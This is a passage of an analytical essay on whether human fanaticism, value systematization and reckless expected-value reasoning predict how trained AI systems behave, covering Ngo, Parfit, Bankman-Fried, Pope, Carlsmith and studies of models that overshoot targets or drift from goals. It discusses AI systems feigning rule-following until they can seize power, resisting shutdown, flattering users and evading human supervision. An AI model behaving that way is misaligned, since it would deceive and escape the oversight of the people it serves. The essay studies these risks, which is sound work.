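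Defenders of radical change reply that Berlin blames the wrong people. Russell Jacoby argues in *Picture Imperfect* (2005) that nationalists, racists and religious sectarians, most of whom had no vision of universal harmony, committed much of the twentieth century's mass violence. Leopold's Congo also supports this reply, since greed was enough to cause mass violence there. Radicals can discover that they are wrong if they follow the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who asked them in *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010) to test whether their proposals are desirable, workable and achievable, and to study working examples such as city budgets that residents help to set.

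Abolitionists are the best counterexample to a general suspicion of radicals. In 1860 nearly four million people were enslaved in the United States, and many moderate politicians were willing to leave them enslaved to preserve the Union. William Lloyd Garrison demanded immediate abolition and accepted no compromise, but he edited newspapers and rejected violence for most of his career. He believed that one great wrong had to end, which doesn't require believing that all good things are compatible.

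## What happens when people make their ethics systematic

The rulers Berlin criticised started from a finished doctrine. People can also reach extreme conclusions by starting from ordinary moral judgements and trying to make them consistent. This process, called systematization, replaces many separate judgements with a few general principles meant to imply them.

In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how making values systematic can change what someone wants. In his account, people come to see their existing values as examples of a simpler, broader one, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of Einstein's relativity. Suppose a woman values honesty, kindness and fairness for their own sake. She notices that all three usually make people's lives go better, and decides that welfare was what mattered all along. She behaves as before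 in familiar situations, but she now lies when a lie would do more good than the truth, because she no longer values honesty for its own sake.

Ngo thinks two pressures determine how far people systematize their values. Simple values give clear answers where older values conflict, while what he calls conservatism keeps people close to the values they already have. His clearest example of systematization is utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare. He thinks it appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than conservatism. Someone who extends her concern for her family to strangers has also systematized her values, but has given up much less of what she valued before.

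Turner and Pope expect a person's many values to keep influencing what she does. Ngo replies that the values can settle into a coalition in which some have almost no influence. A mind could therefore start with many partial checks on extreme behavior and lose them through reasoning.

### Parfit's steps to the Repugnant Conclusion

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known example of where consistency can lead. His Repugnant Conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Adding up welfare leads to this conclusion, since 2,000 billion people at a welfare of 1 have twice the total of 10 billion people at 100. Parfit also found an argument for it that doesn't require adding up welfare.

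Population A is the ten billion people at 100. A second group of ten billion people, at 60, lives so far away that neither group knows about the other. Parfit calls adding this group mere addition. The original people are as well off as before and the new ones have good lives, so the result, A+, seems no worse than A. In population B, all 20 billion people are at 81. The average in A+ is 80, so B has a higher average and more equality, and seems better than A+. It follows that B is better than A.

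The same two steps apply to B. The first adds 20 billion people at 60% of the current welfare level. The second replaces this mixed population with one of the same size in which everyone has the same welfare, slightly above the mixed population's average. Each round doubles the population and cuts everyone's welfare by 19%.

| Rounds | People | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 100 |
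| 1 | 20 billion | 81 |
| 2 | 40 billion | 66 |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 12 |
| 22 | 42 quadrillion | 0.97 |

Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, sets out four claims that can't all be true. The first is that adding worthwhile lives doesn't make things worse. The second is that, of two populations of the same size, one with more equality and higher average welfare is better. The third is that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The fourth is that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion must therefore give up at least one of the other three claims.

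Other arguments lead to the conclusion too. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, report formal proofs that nobody can avoid it without rejecting some other principle. Ranking populations by average welfare blocks Parfit's argument at its first step, but the encyclopedia article *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) points out that this has counterintuitive results of its own. If ten billion people have a welfare level of 100, adding a billion at 90 lowers the average to about 99.1, while adding one person in constant agony hardly changes it. Someone who cared only about the average would have to prefer adding the person in agony.

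Nobody can create 42 quadrillion people, so accepting the conclusion has had little chance to do harm, but principles about risk apply to decisions people already make.

### Tiny chances of enormous goods

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting anything, and he dies that night.

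If he wants to avoid this, he must either refuse some swap no matter how large its prize, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, or deny that "better than" is transitive. They call accepting the whole sequence recklessness. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defends roughly the same view, that a large enough finite prize makes up for any low probability of winning it, as long as the probability is above zero. Decision theorists call this view fanaticism, a technical term that doesn't imply political fanaticism.

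In Wilkinson's main example, a donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets, which will certainly save one person from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research will almost certainly fail, but it has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Expected value theory ranks options by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. By that calculation, the research is better even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

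### The price of refusing

Wilkinson says his own intuition rejects this result. He defends it by asking what someone must accept to avoid it.

Suppose a woman won't give up one saved life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more lives, however many. She might still give up a benefit worth a millionth of a life for such a chance. But if that benefit and the number of lives she might save both grow a million times larger, she refuses, though the odds are the same. If every life matters equally, it is odd for her answer to depend on the scale.

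If instead she won't give up even a trivial certain benefit for a one-in-a-trillion chance at any prize, then somewhere between those odds and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as anyone likes, where no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one. She would then treat an imperceptible difference in probability as more important than a billion lives.

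Wilkinson's strangest objection is that a person who rejects fanaticism would choose differently depending on her beliefs about ancient Egyptians, whom she can't affect. If she cares about the total value of all history, she is uncertain about it, partly because she doesn't know how good life was in Egypt. When that uncertainty is spread widely enough, the long shot raises her chance of reaching any given total by more than a small certain gain does, so she should take the long shot. If she then spent years on research and learned exactly how good life in Egypt was, she would stop preferring the long shot, whatever she had found. She knows this before she starts, yet she must prefer the long shot until she has done the research.

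Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the Egypt argument against philosophers who dispute it. But accepting fanaticism has troubling consequences too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could build a magnificent finite utopia, but if they were reckless, they would probably spend almost everything on research into infinite value, even as it kept failing.

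In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the choice and argues that people can use decision theory where it works and set it aside where it leads to absurdity, without being irrational. Most people already do this. It leaves them without a rule for when to set the theory aside, but people managed without formal decision theory for nearly all of history.

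### Double or nothing at 51%

Sam Bankman-Fried, the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he planned to give his money away. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, and he strongly agreed. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of everything disappearing. Bankman-Fried checked that the two Earths wouldn't affect each other, and agreed to keep playing, double or nothing. When Cowen suggested that this would end in nonexistence, he replied that it might lead to an enormously valuable existence instead.

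Each round multiplies the chance of survival by 0.51 and the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths, if anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | about 1 in 700,000 | about a million | 1.49 |

The expected number keeps growing because the prizes grow faster than the chances of winning them shrink. Another round always has a higher expected value than stopping, so someone who follows the rule indefinitely is virtually certain to destroy everything. Satisfaction rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling of income. Someone who valued her wealth that way would never stake it all, and at these odds she would bet 2% of it each round.

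Bankman-Fried applied similar reasoning to money. He told 80,000 Hours (2022), a career-advice organisation, that someone who wants to do as much good as possible should take more risk than someone earning for himself, because the latter soon runs out of useful things to buy. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he predicted that such altruists would be "disproportionately represented amongst the most and maybe least successful". In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin considers rejecting Bankman-Fried's assumption that each extra dollar does as much good as the last.

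FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, testified that he didn't think rules against lying and stealing could be justified within utilitarianism, and that his only rule was to maximize utility. The view she described is close to that of the person in Ngo's example who stops valuing honesty for its own sake.

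There are other explanations for what Bankman-Fried did. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so she had a reason to blame him. His companies had borrowed heavily, and when lenders wanted their money back in 2022, using customers' deposits delayed the collapse. He also spent lavishly on property, publicity and political donations. After the collapse, he agreed with a Vox reporter that his talk about ethics had partly served his reputation.

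People also commit fraud without a philosophy to justify it. Alex Mashinsky, who ran the crypto lender Celsius, was sentenced to 12 years for a fraud from the same period. Most utilitarians think stealing does harm in the long run, partly because it destroys trust. Bankman-Fried's principle may have weakened his scruples about stealing, but he also had ordinary reasons to want to set them aside.

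### Where people refuse to follow

The philosopher John Rawls described a method, reflective equilibrium, that lets people reason systematically without following a principle wherever it leads. They adjust their principles to fit their judgements about cases, and their judgements to fit their principles, until the two agree. Someone using this method who finds Parfit's conclusion appalling can treat that as evidence against one of the steps leading to it, even before she knows which. But the method protects only the judgements she is confident of, and two careful people can use it and reach very different conclusions.

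Susan Wolf objected to making morality the whole of life. In *Moral Saints* (1982), she described someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. If he spends all his time feeding the hungry, he can't read novels, play the oboe or improve his tennis. Wolf didn't want herself or the people she loved to be like him, because she thought a good life includes things that aren't moral achievements.

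Bernard Williams made a related objection about personal commitments. He considered a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Williams thought that if the man saves her because he has worked out that morality permits it, he has had "one thought too many". He should save her because she is his wife. A utilitarian can approve of saving her, but only if doing so produces the most good. The woman Ngo describes lost her commitment to honesty in the same way, by making it depend on this kind of calculation.

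Beckstead and Thomas show that moral uncertainty can push someone toward an extreme, even though doubting a theory is also a reason not to follow it to one. Suppose she is 99% confident in a theory on which extra lives can never be worth more than 1 in total, and 1% confident in a second on which each life adds 0.001 without limit. If she weights each theory's values by her confidence in it, then once about 99,000 lives are at stake, the second theory counts for more than the first ever could. Her problem is the same as that of the diver who wants both air and endless resources. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, accepts the result and argues that fanaticism prevails.

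The result depends on adding the theories up. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested treating moral theories like parties in a parliament, with seats in proportion to a person's confidence in each. Delegates for a theory with 1% of the seats could then bargain for something that matters under that theory, but they couldn't control every decision.

Philosophers have also become less willing to let one intuition rule out a theory. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers and economists agreed that a theory isn't inadequate merely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They weren't asking anyone to accept the conclusion. But in Ngo's terms they loosened a conservative restraint, so they resisted the demand to avoid the conclusion more than they resisted systematizing.

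### Whether reflection changes behaviour

People who study ethics for a living don't seem to behave much better than their colleagues, which suggests that systematic ethics doesn't strongly influence behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors in a 2014 study. Sixty per cent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 38% of all the professors. Ethicists didn't behave clearly better on any of the other issues either, such as voting, giving to charity and replying to students' emails.

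Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They also found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues, but this time ethicists both disapproved more of eating meat and reported eating less of it.

Comparing professors can't show what reflection does, because professors choose their own subjects. A classroom experiment that Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported in 2020 avoids this problem. It covered 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes, some of whom studied the ethics of eating meat while others studied charitable giving. The researchers checked campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. Among students who studied meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%. It stayed at 52% among students who studied charitable giving. A second study by the same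 team found a similar fall, from 51% to 42%.

So an argument can change what people do, even against a strong appetite, but in this study it changed only a few purchases in every hundred. The receipts didn't cover what students ate elsewhere, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the reading, the discussion or something else caused the change.

Professional philosophers haven't converged on one ethical system. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of English-speaking philosophers, about 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. About 32% favoured deontology, which is based on duties and rules, and 37% favoured virtue ethics, which is based on good character. In the same survey, 22% thought one should push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, and 56% thought one shouldn't.

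These results support the reassuring reading of people's behaviour, but they don't show why philosophers stop short of fully acting on their principles. The ethicists may have kept eating meat because they also valued pleasure and tradition, in which case their other values limited how far they took the principle. But if they kept eating it out of habit or weak will, a mind that acted more reliably on its conclusions would lose that limit.

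### Whether a more capable reasoner would systematize more

Ngo argues that capable minds have a reason to systematize their values, because separate values are often too vague to settle hard cases. A person whose rules forbid both lying and causing harm has no way to decide when she must do one or the other. A mind meets such conflicts more often as it faces more new situations. A capable mind can also notice that parts of its thinking don't make sense and try to fix them.

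In the replies to Ngo's post, one commenter asked why someone who values three things would switch to valuing a fourth that summarises them neatly. That person could use the summary as a shortcut and keep checking it against the originals. The commenter thinks people drift towards the summary because they forget it was only a shortcut. If so, a better reasoner might drift less. Ngo answered that the original values were never precise enough to check against, just as biologists' idea of fitness was muddled before Darwin.

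A second commenter compared moral judgement with chess. Beginners learn simple rules about what each piece is worth, while experts learn more and more exceptions. On this view, skill makes judgement more detailed, not simpler. Another reader objected that chess players have one overriding aim, to win, and that every exception serves it.

Psychological evidence suggests that people learn the habit of making their ethics systematic. Jonathan Haidt asked twelve groups about acts that disgusted them but hurt nobody, such as a man having sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. Students at the University of Pennsylvania were the only group in which a majority, 73%, tolerated the act with the chicken. They readily explained their answers in terms of harm. When Haidt asked working-class adults a few blocks away why such acts were wrong, many were puzzled that he needed a reason. The two groups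 differed in schooling and culture, so the gap isn't good evidence that cleverer people systematize more.

Ngo expects AI systems to be more conservative than people, if anything. Human brains have less capacity and less data than large artificial networks, so they have a greater need for simple principles that cover many cases. He also warns against generalizing from moral philosophy, because people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food.

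## How human minds and their circumstances differ from trained AI systems

Other differences between people and AI systems matter more than capacity, which Ngo emphasizes. Some make the human evidence less reassuring about AI, and others make it less alarming.

### Genomes and networks

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope divides a learner into three levels to show why natural selection is a poor analogy for AI training.

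| Level | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that set up the learning | Genome | Training code |
| Store of what the learner has picked up | Connections between neurons | Weights, the model's internal numbers |
| Thinking in the moment | Firing of neurons | Activations |

Gradient descent changes what a system has learned. Natural selection acts almost entirely on the brain's design, so each generation has to learn anew. A woman in a modern city who uses contraception learned her goals there, not on the savannah. Pope therefore describes the move from ancestral to modern life as training two copies of the same design on different data. Two such copies will usually differ from each other more than a single trained system changes when it meets new situations, so people who reason from contraception to AI expect too much drift.

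Pope applies the same reasoning to ice cream. People like it because eating it triggers a reward, so an AI would not acquire an equivalent taste if developers never rewarded the equivalent act. He admits that avoiding such rewards is hard when developers don't know exactly what their reward signal favours. Several commenters on his post objected that developers can only reward what comes up in training. The system may later find an option unlike anything it met there, and its training may be consistent with either liking or disliking that option.

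In a short reply, Yudkowsky asked for Pope's strongest single point and said he was surprised that anyone would answer an unrehearsed podcast when his written arguments were available. One of those arguments is that natural selection, which failed to make people pursue genetic fitness, is the only case we know about. A commenter answered that there are billions of cases, because every person's values differ from what their reward system reinforces. A father who loves his daughter wants her to be well, and doesn't want the signal in his brain that helped form the attachment. So even if learning within a lifetime is the right comparison, a mind can end up wanting something other than what its training rewarded.

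In the online material to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument that doesn't depend on genomes. Squirrels bury nuts without planning for winter, because an instinct to bury them was easier for evolution to produce than a mind that understands seasons. Gradient descent similarly tends to keep whatever improves behaviour soonest. Models rewarded for pleasing users seem to have developed something like an urge to flatter, which misfired badly with users at risk of psychosis.

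Steven Byrnes also rejects the comparison with natural selection, but he is less hopeful about the implications for AI. If the right comparison is learning within a lifetime, a great deal depends on the reward signal. Genes give people social rewards, such as pleasure in a friend's approval, and nobody yet knows how to write a good equivalent for a machine.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that humans bred for friendliness and obedience would probably stay friendly and obedient across the present range of human ability. A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares replied that tigers are orange because their prey can't tell orange from green, so selection never acted on how the coat looks to a person. Similarly, breeders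 who wanted flat-faced dogs also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

A breeder who notices the breathing problems can do something about them, though. Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay reviewing the book, points out that anyone who had tested our ancestors could have shown that they didn't value genetic fitness for its own sake. Nobody was there to test them, but developers can test a model and retrain it. This weakens the worrying reading only moderately, because tests can miss things and a system might behave well only while someone is testing it.

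The difference between genomes and networks greatly reduces how much we can learn about AI from birth rates, but it does not weaken the evidence from addiction and fanaticism, which develop within a lifetime.

### Inborn social drives

*Human Values Are Contingent*, from the online material to *If Anyone Builds It*, guesses that sympathy grew out of early hominids' need to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Other brains are hard to predict, but a hominid could use its own similar brain to imagine being the other one and see what it would think. Imagining another's feelings produces some real feeling, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. On this account, our ancestors developed this shortcut before they were clever enough to work out their alliances by explicit reasoning, and in time it broadened into general kindness.

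Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because an AI system has no toes and no nerves that signal pain, it must learn to model people from scratch, as things unlike itself. It could then predict that a person will scream without having any reaction like a wince. They compare people who expect sympathy from an AI to someone who has only seen biological arms and so might expect a robot arm to need blood. They admit that their story about hominids is oversimplified. They also think that accidents of culture played a part, such as the belief that God made all people equal, which helped to end slavery.

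Training on human writing might produce sympathy by the opposite route. The system first learns to model people, and its own behaviour then comes from that model, so it may treat an injured person as a kind character in its training text would. It is hard to say how well this would hold in situations the text doesn't cover.

Psychopathy is a partial test of what inborn sympathy contributes. Roughly one adult in a hundred meets strict clinical criteria for it, and its traits include little empathy or remorse. Psychopaths grow up with the same schools, books and laws as everyone else, and they generally know what honesty and cruelty are. Some do great harm, but they mostly want ordinary things, such as money, sex and status. So if a mind lacks inborn sympathy, the reassuring reading is much weaker where other people's welfare is at stake, but only slightly weaker on whether the mind's own wants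 stay moderate.

AI systems also lack some inborn drives that make people dangerous. *The Selfish Machine* suggests that superintelligent aliens might want to dominate us because they probably evolved by natural selection. Moulay Ismail's enormous family and Niyazov's golden statue came from evolved desires for sex and admiration, which nobody needs to give a machine. This weakens the worrying reading only a little, because power is useful for almost any goal, and some researchers expect competition between AI developers to act as a kind of natural selection in which the most selfish systems spread.

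### Human concepts before goals

Developers usually train a language model to predict a vast amount of human text before they reward it for behaving as they want. This first stage, pretraining, gives the model human concepts early, so it already has some idea of what honesty is when developers begin to reward honesty. Carlsmith contrasts this with natural selection, which could not have made people care directly about genetic fitness, because nobody had that concept until recently. Pope compares natural selection to someone who must get a plane to an airport only by shaping its fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is.

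Pope also argues that developers can instil a tendency more easily when the training data contain many examples of it. Yudkowsky's standard examples of tasks that are hard to make safe include copying a strawberry cell by cell without destroying the world. Almost nobody in human writing cares only about doing that, while a great many people keep promises and weigh one thing against another.

A model can understand honesty without caring about it, as many liars do. Human writing also describes telling people what they want to hear, and a model that did that could earn much the same rewards as an honest one. Human writing describes zealots and tyrants too. Carlsmith claims only that early knowledge of human concepts makes them more likely to shape the system's motives, which seems fair. Pretraining moderately weakens the worrying reading, and it makes genetic fitness a particularly poor precedent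 for AI.

### Rivals, law and the body

Decent behaviour often pays between equals. Suppose two neighbours exchange favours every week, and each gets 3 from a fair exchange. A neighbour who cheats gets 5 that week, but the other then refuses to cooperate, and the cheat gets *p* in every later week. If *δ* is the chance that their dealings continue for another week, fairness is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total and cheating is worth 5 + *δp*/(1 − *δ*). Fairness is at least as good when

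*δ* ≥ 2/(5 − *p*).

If *p*, which measures how well the cheat does alone, is 1, a 50% chance of meeting again is enough to make fairness worthwhile. If *p* is 2, the chance must be at least 67%. Once *p* reaches 3, cheating is always the better choice, because the cheat no longer needs the neighbour.

Most people have lived among others about as strong as themselves. Law and reputation also lower *p* for the strong, who may lose their freedom or friends if they cheat. People show some kindness without these pressures, as when they care for pets or give anonymously, but their treatment of chickens suggests that this kindness doesn't reach very far. A system much more capable than people would not need them, so the inequality strongly weakens the reassuring reading for such a system. It weakens the reading only slightly for a system that depends on its developers for hardware and electricity.

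An employer can delegate work to a stranger partly because courts, contracts and professional norms limit what the stranger will do. Voudouris and colleagues argue that AI systems lack those limits, so their safety depends heavily on human judgement. People choose the training data, say which answers they prefer, audit the systems, and watch them work. The researchers list five weaknesses in this supervision: human judgement is biased and changes with context, and people disagree about values, have limited attention, struggle to work out what would have happened otherwise, and can't verify work beyond their expertise.

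Limited attention alone is a severe constraint on human supervision. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each action can check 240 in an eight-hour day. A thousand AI agents that each act once a minute take 1.44 million actions in 24 hours, or 6,000 times as many. Voudouris and colleagues want research from the cognitive and social sciences to strengthen human supervision, so they don't regard the gap as permanent.

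The body also restrains people. Eating ends hunger, fatigue ends the day's work, and death ends whatever a person is pursuing. An AI system has no such limits unless someone builds them in. It can work around the clock and much faster than a person. Someone who wants to weaken an appetite may have to take medicine for years, but a system that could edit its own weights might remove a desire or a scruple in one step. Some systems, however, run for a single task and keep no memory of it, which is a tight limit of another kind.

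Developers also have a reason to train persistence, since customers pay for systems that finish long tasks. Such training could remove the readiness to stop that made lottery winners and satisficers look moderate. Carlsmith agrees that customers want systems that pursue results over several years, but he sees no clear commercial reason to build one that cares about the whole future of the universe. He thinks systems with short-term aims could do a lot of useful work, such as watching other systems for suspicious behaviour. AI systems' lack of bodily limits and their training for persistence together moderately weaken the reassuring reading of the human evidence.

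### Billions of people, a few models

The reassuring reading of the human evidence relies on most people being moderate. But a few companies train the most capable AI models, and each model can run as many copies at once. Suppose one learner in 1,000 becomes a fanatic. A million people would include about 1,000 fanatics and 999,000 others who could restrain them. A million copies of one model would have the same expected number of fanatics, but there would be a 99.9% chance that none were fanatics and a 0.1% chance that all were, leaving no moderate copies to restrain them.

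Variety also makes it harder to carry out a terrible order. If each of 20 officials has an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all obey is about one in a million. If 20 exact copies receive the same order in the same situation, they will all do the same thing, so the chance that all obey is 50%.

Real copies aren't that uniform, because they receive different instructions and their output usually involves some randomness. Carlsmith sees this variation as an advantage, because if a few copies misbehave when they meet something strange, people can use the rest to catch them and fix the problem. That works only if the fault comes from what those few copies met and not from something all the copies share. Copies are also easier to test than people. A developer who studies one copy learns something about all of them, while an employer who hires one honest person learns little about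 the next.

Billions of people also provide less evidence about learning than their number suggests. They share nearly all their genes, and most of them grow up in families who teach them right from wrong, so they are closer to one experiment with small variations than to billions of separate ones. An AI system is a different experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the variation itself a bad sign, because engineers want the same process to give the same result every time. For all these reasons, the small number of models strongly weakens any argument based on "most people".

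### Rules that work as filters

Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a world of almost no value to people, and he finds it plausible that present training methods produce strange, inhuman motives. But he disagrees about what developers need to build. He thinks a safe system needs to follow instructions and reject what he calls rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or taking control from people, but doesn't need goals that people would be happy to see it pursue without limit. Carlsmith was about to start a job at Anthropic when he published the essay, and says that he speaks only for himself.

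He compares this to a person with a rule against lying. She asks whether an action is a lie, drops it if it is, and chooses among the remaining options for other reasons. She isn't trying to find the most honest action, or to minimize the number of lies in the world or even the number she tells. She would refuse to lie today even if she foresaw that refusing would lead her to tell five lies later.

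Errors in a learned concept matter more when a system uses the concept as a goal than as a filter. Carlsmith illustrates this with the difference between recognizing cats in photographs and creating the most cat-like image possible. An image classifier with an odd concept of a cat may make mistakes that no person would but still label most new photographs correctly. If a system searched for the image that scored highest on that concept, the oddities would matter much more.

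Carlsmith applies this to an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The AI may still reject every lie that matters. Honest people also disagree about strange cases, and that usually isn't a reason to distrust them. Even if the AI looked for the most schmonest action, he sees no reason that action would involve taking over the world. Long-term goals are different, because power helps to achieve almost all of them.

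This also lets him answer the argument that one unlimited desire is enough to make a system dangerous. He replies that it would be enough only if taking over had almost no downside for the system. Otherwise, its dislike of the available methods and its fear of failure could outweigh a small ambition, especially if developers limit its opportunities.

The main objection he grants is that a system pursuing a goal will look for a way around its rules. If it won't lie, it may find a way to gain power without lying. Suppose one option in ten breaks a rule, and the filter independently has a 1% chance of missing each one.

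| Options considered | Options that break the rule | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | over 99.99% |

If breaking the rule doesn't help with the goal, the system will choose an option that breaks it only about once in 1,000 decisions, however many options it considers. But if the options that break the rule serve the goal best, the system will choose one whenever one gets through. The cat comparison fits the first case better, because ordinary photographs aren't selected to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

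Carlsmith grants other objections. A rule needs enough weight to outweigh a large gain from breaking it, but too much weight could make the system too cautious to be useful. A system might change how it understands the world, so that its old concept of lying no longer applies. Advanced minds may also strongly tend to resist orders. And a system might only pretend to follow the rules until it had a chance to break them, in which case its good behaviour in training would prove very little.

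Systematization is another danger, because a system that reflected on its values might turn its filter into a calculation, as the woman in Ngo's example did with honesty.

Carlsmith thinks rules could work for systems of intermediate ability, which have fewer ways to seize power and which people can still check. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on rules in systems that are smarter than humans and have strange motives. He points out that critics have not shown rules to be fragile in the way they say long-term goals are. He is right, but the lack of such an argument is only modestly reassuring. Being able to train rules instead of goals moderately weakens the worrying reading, but less so as a system gains more options.

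| Difference between AI systems and people | Reading it weakens, for AI | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent changes the mind itself, not a genome | Worrying | Strongly for birth rates, not at all for addiction or fanaticism |
| Developers can test and retrain a system | Worrying | Moderately |
| No inborn sympathy | Reassuring | Strongly for the treatment of others, weakly for moderate wants |
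| No inborn appetite for dominance | Worrying | Weakly |
| Human concepts before goals | Worrying | Moderately |
| No equals, and few norms or institutions | Reassuring | Strongly for systems that don't need people, weakly for those that do |
| No hunger, fatigue or death, and training for persistence | Reassuring | Moderately |
| A few models with many copies | Reassuring | Strongly |
| Developers can train rules that work as filters | Worrying | Moderately, and less as options multiply |

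## Trained models put to the tests used on humans

Researchers can give trained models some of the tests that psychologists gave people, so they don't have to rely entirely on comparing brains with networks. Most of the published tests used small models from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

### Stopping at enough

People stop eating when they are full, without being told to. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether a language model can keep a quantity within bounds when it is told that bounds exist. The study ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini through four simple simulations, ten times each for 100 steps. At each step the model received its current state and latest reward, and replied with one or two whole numbers, such as how many potatoes to eat.

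| Simulation | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable crop | Harvest steadily without running down the stock that regrows | Claude took too much, GPT too little |
| One bodily level | Keep it near a target despite random changes | Both mostly succeeded |
| Two bodily levels | Keep both near their targets | Both models sometimes pushed one far past its target |
| Two stockpiles | Divide ten units a step, with each extra unit worth less | Both models tended to put everything into one |

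The failures usually began after a period of competent behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept two levels close to their targets for 41 steps, then began consuming too much for one of them and finished 227 above a target of 100. In another, it consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, up to 325. It ended almost 11,000 above the target.

In the stockpile simulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it put all ten units into the first stockpile. It ended with 1,076 units in one and 154 in the other, when it could have had 615 in each. By the measure that the parents used for the school timetable, the square root of the product, this result scores 407, while an even split would have scored 615. Adding a sentence to the instructions about the benefit of balance improved the results, although some runs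 still failed.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that failures start at different steps and favour different quantities, so averages would hide them. That is a good reason not to average the quantities, but they could still have counted the failed runs. With ten runs per simulation, the count would give only a rough failure rate. If three runs out of ten failed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

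The researchers suggest several causes and don't settle on one. Training may add rewards together, counting every unit the same wherever it goes. Stockpiles of 1,076 and 154 would then be worth as much as two of 615, so a model would have no reason to avoid the lopsided choice. Or reinforcement learning may leave a habit of always seeking more, which returns when a model loses track of its task. This second explanation fits poorly with the models' success with a single bodily level, because the habit should have appeared there too.

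Repetition is another possible cause. After 50 steps, much of the text a language model has to continue is its own earlier answers, so it may follow their pattern and neglect the instructions at the top. The run that climbed to 325 did so in steps of exactly 5, which looks more like continuing a number sequence than wanting more food. In the crop simulation, GPT-4o mini began harvesting 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation and was still doing so at step 100. The simulations don't strictly require the model to see its earlier answers, so researchers could test this explanation by hiding them.

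*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gives some support to the idea that a model's history matters. Researchers told agents to maximize the profits of a fictional hedge fund. Recent models kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it, but when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued to drift. Repetition therefore probably explains part of the runaway behaviour. It differs from a want that can't be satisfied, but it is no safer when a quantity has to stay within limits.

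### Slot machines

Surveys of human gambling count the people who get into trouble. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a simulated slot machine and counted how often they lost everything. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemma-2-9B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. Each game began with $100. The machine paid out three times the stake 30% of the time, so a $10 bet lost $1 on average, and a player trying to maximize their average winnings would stop immediately.

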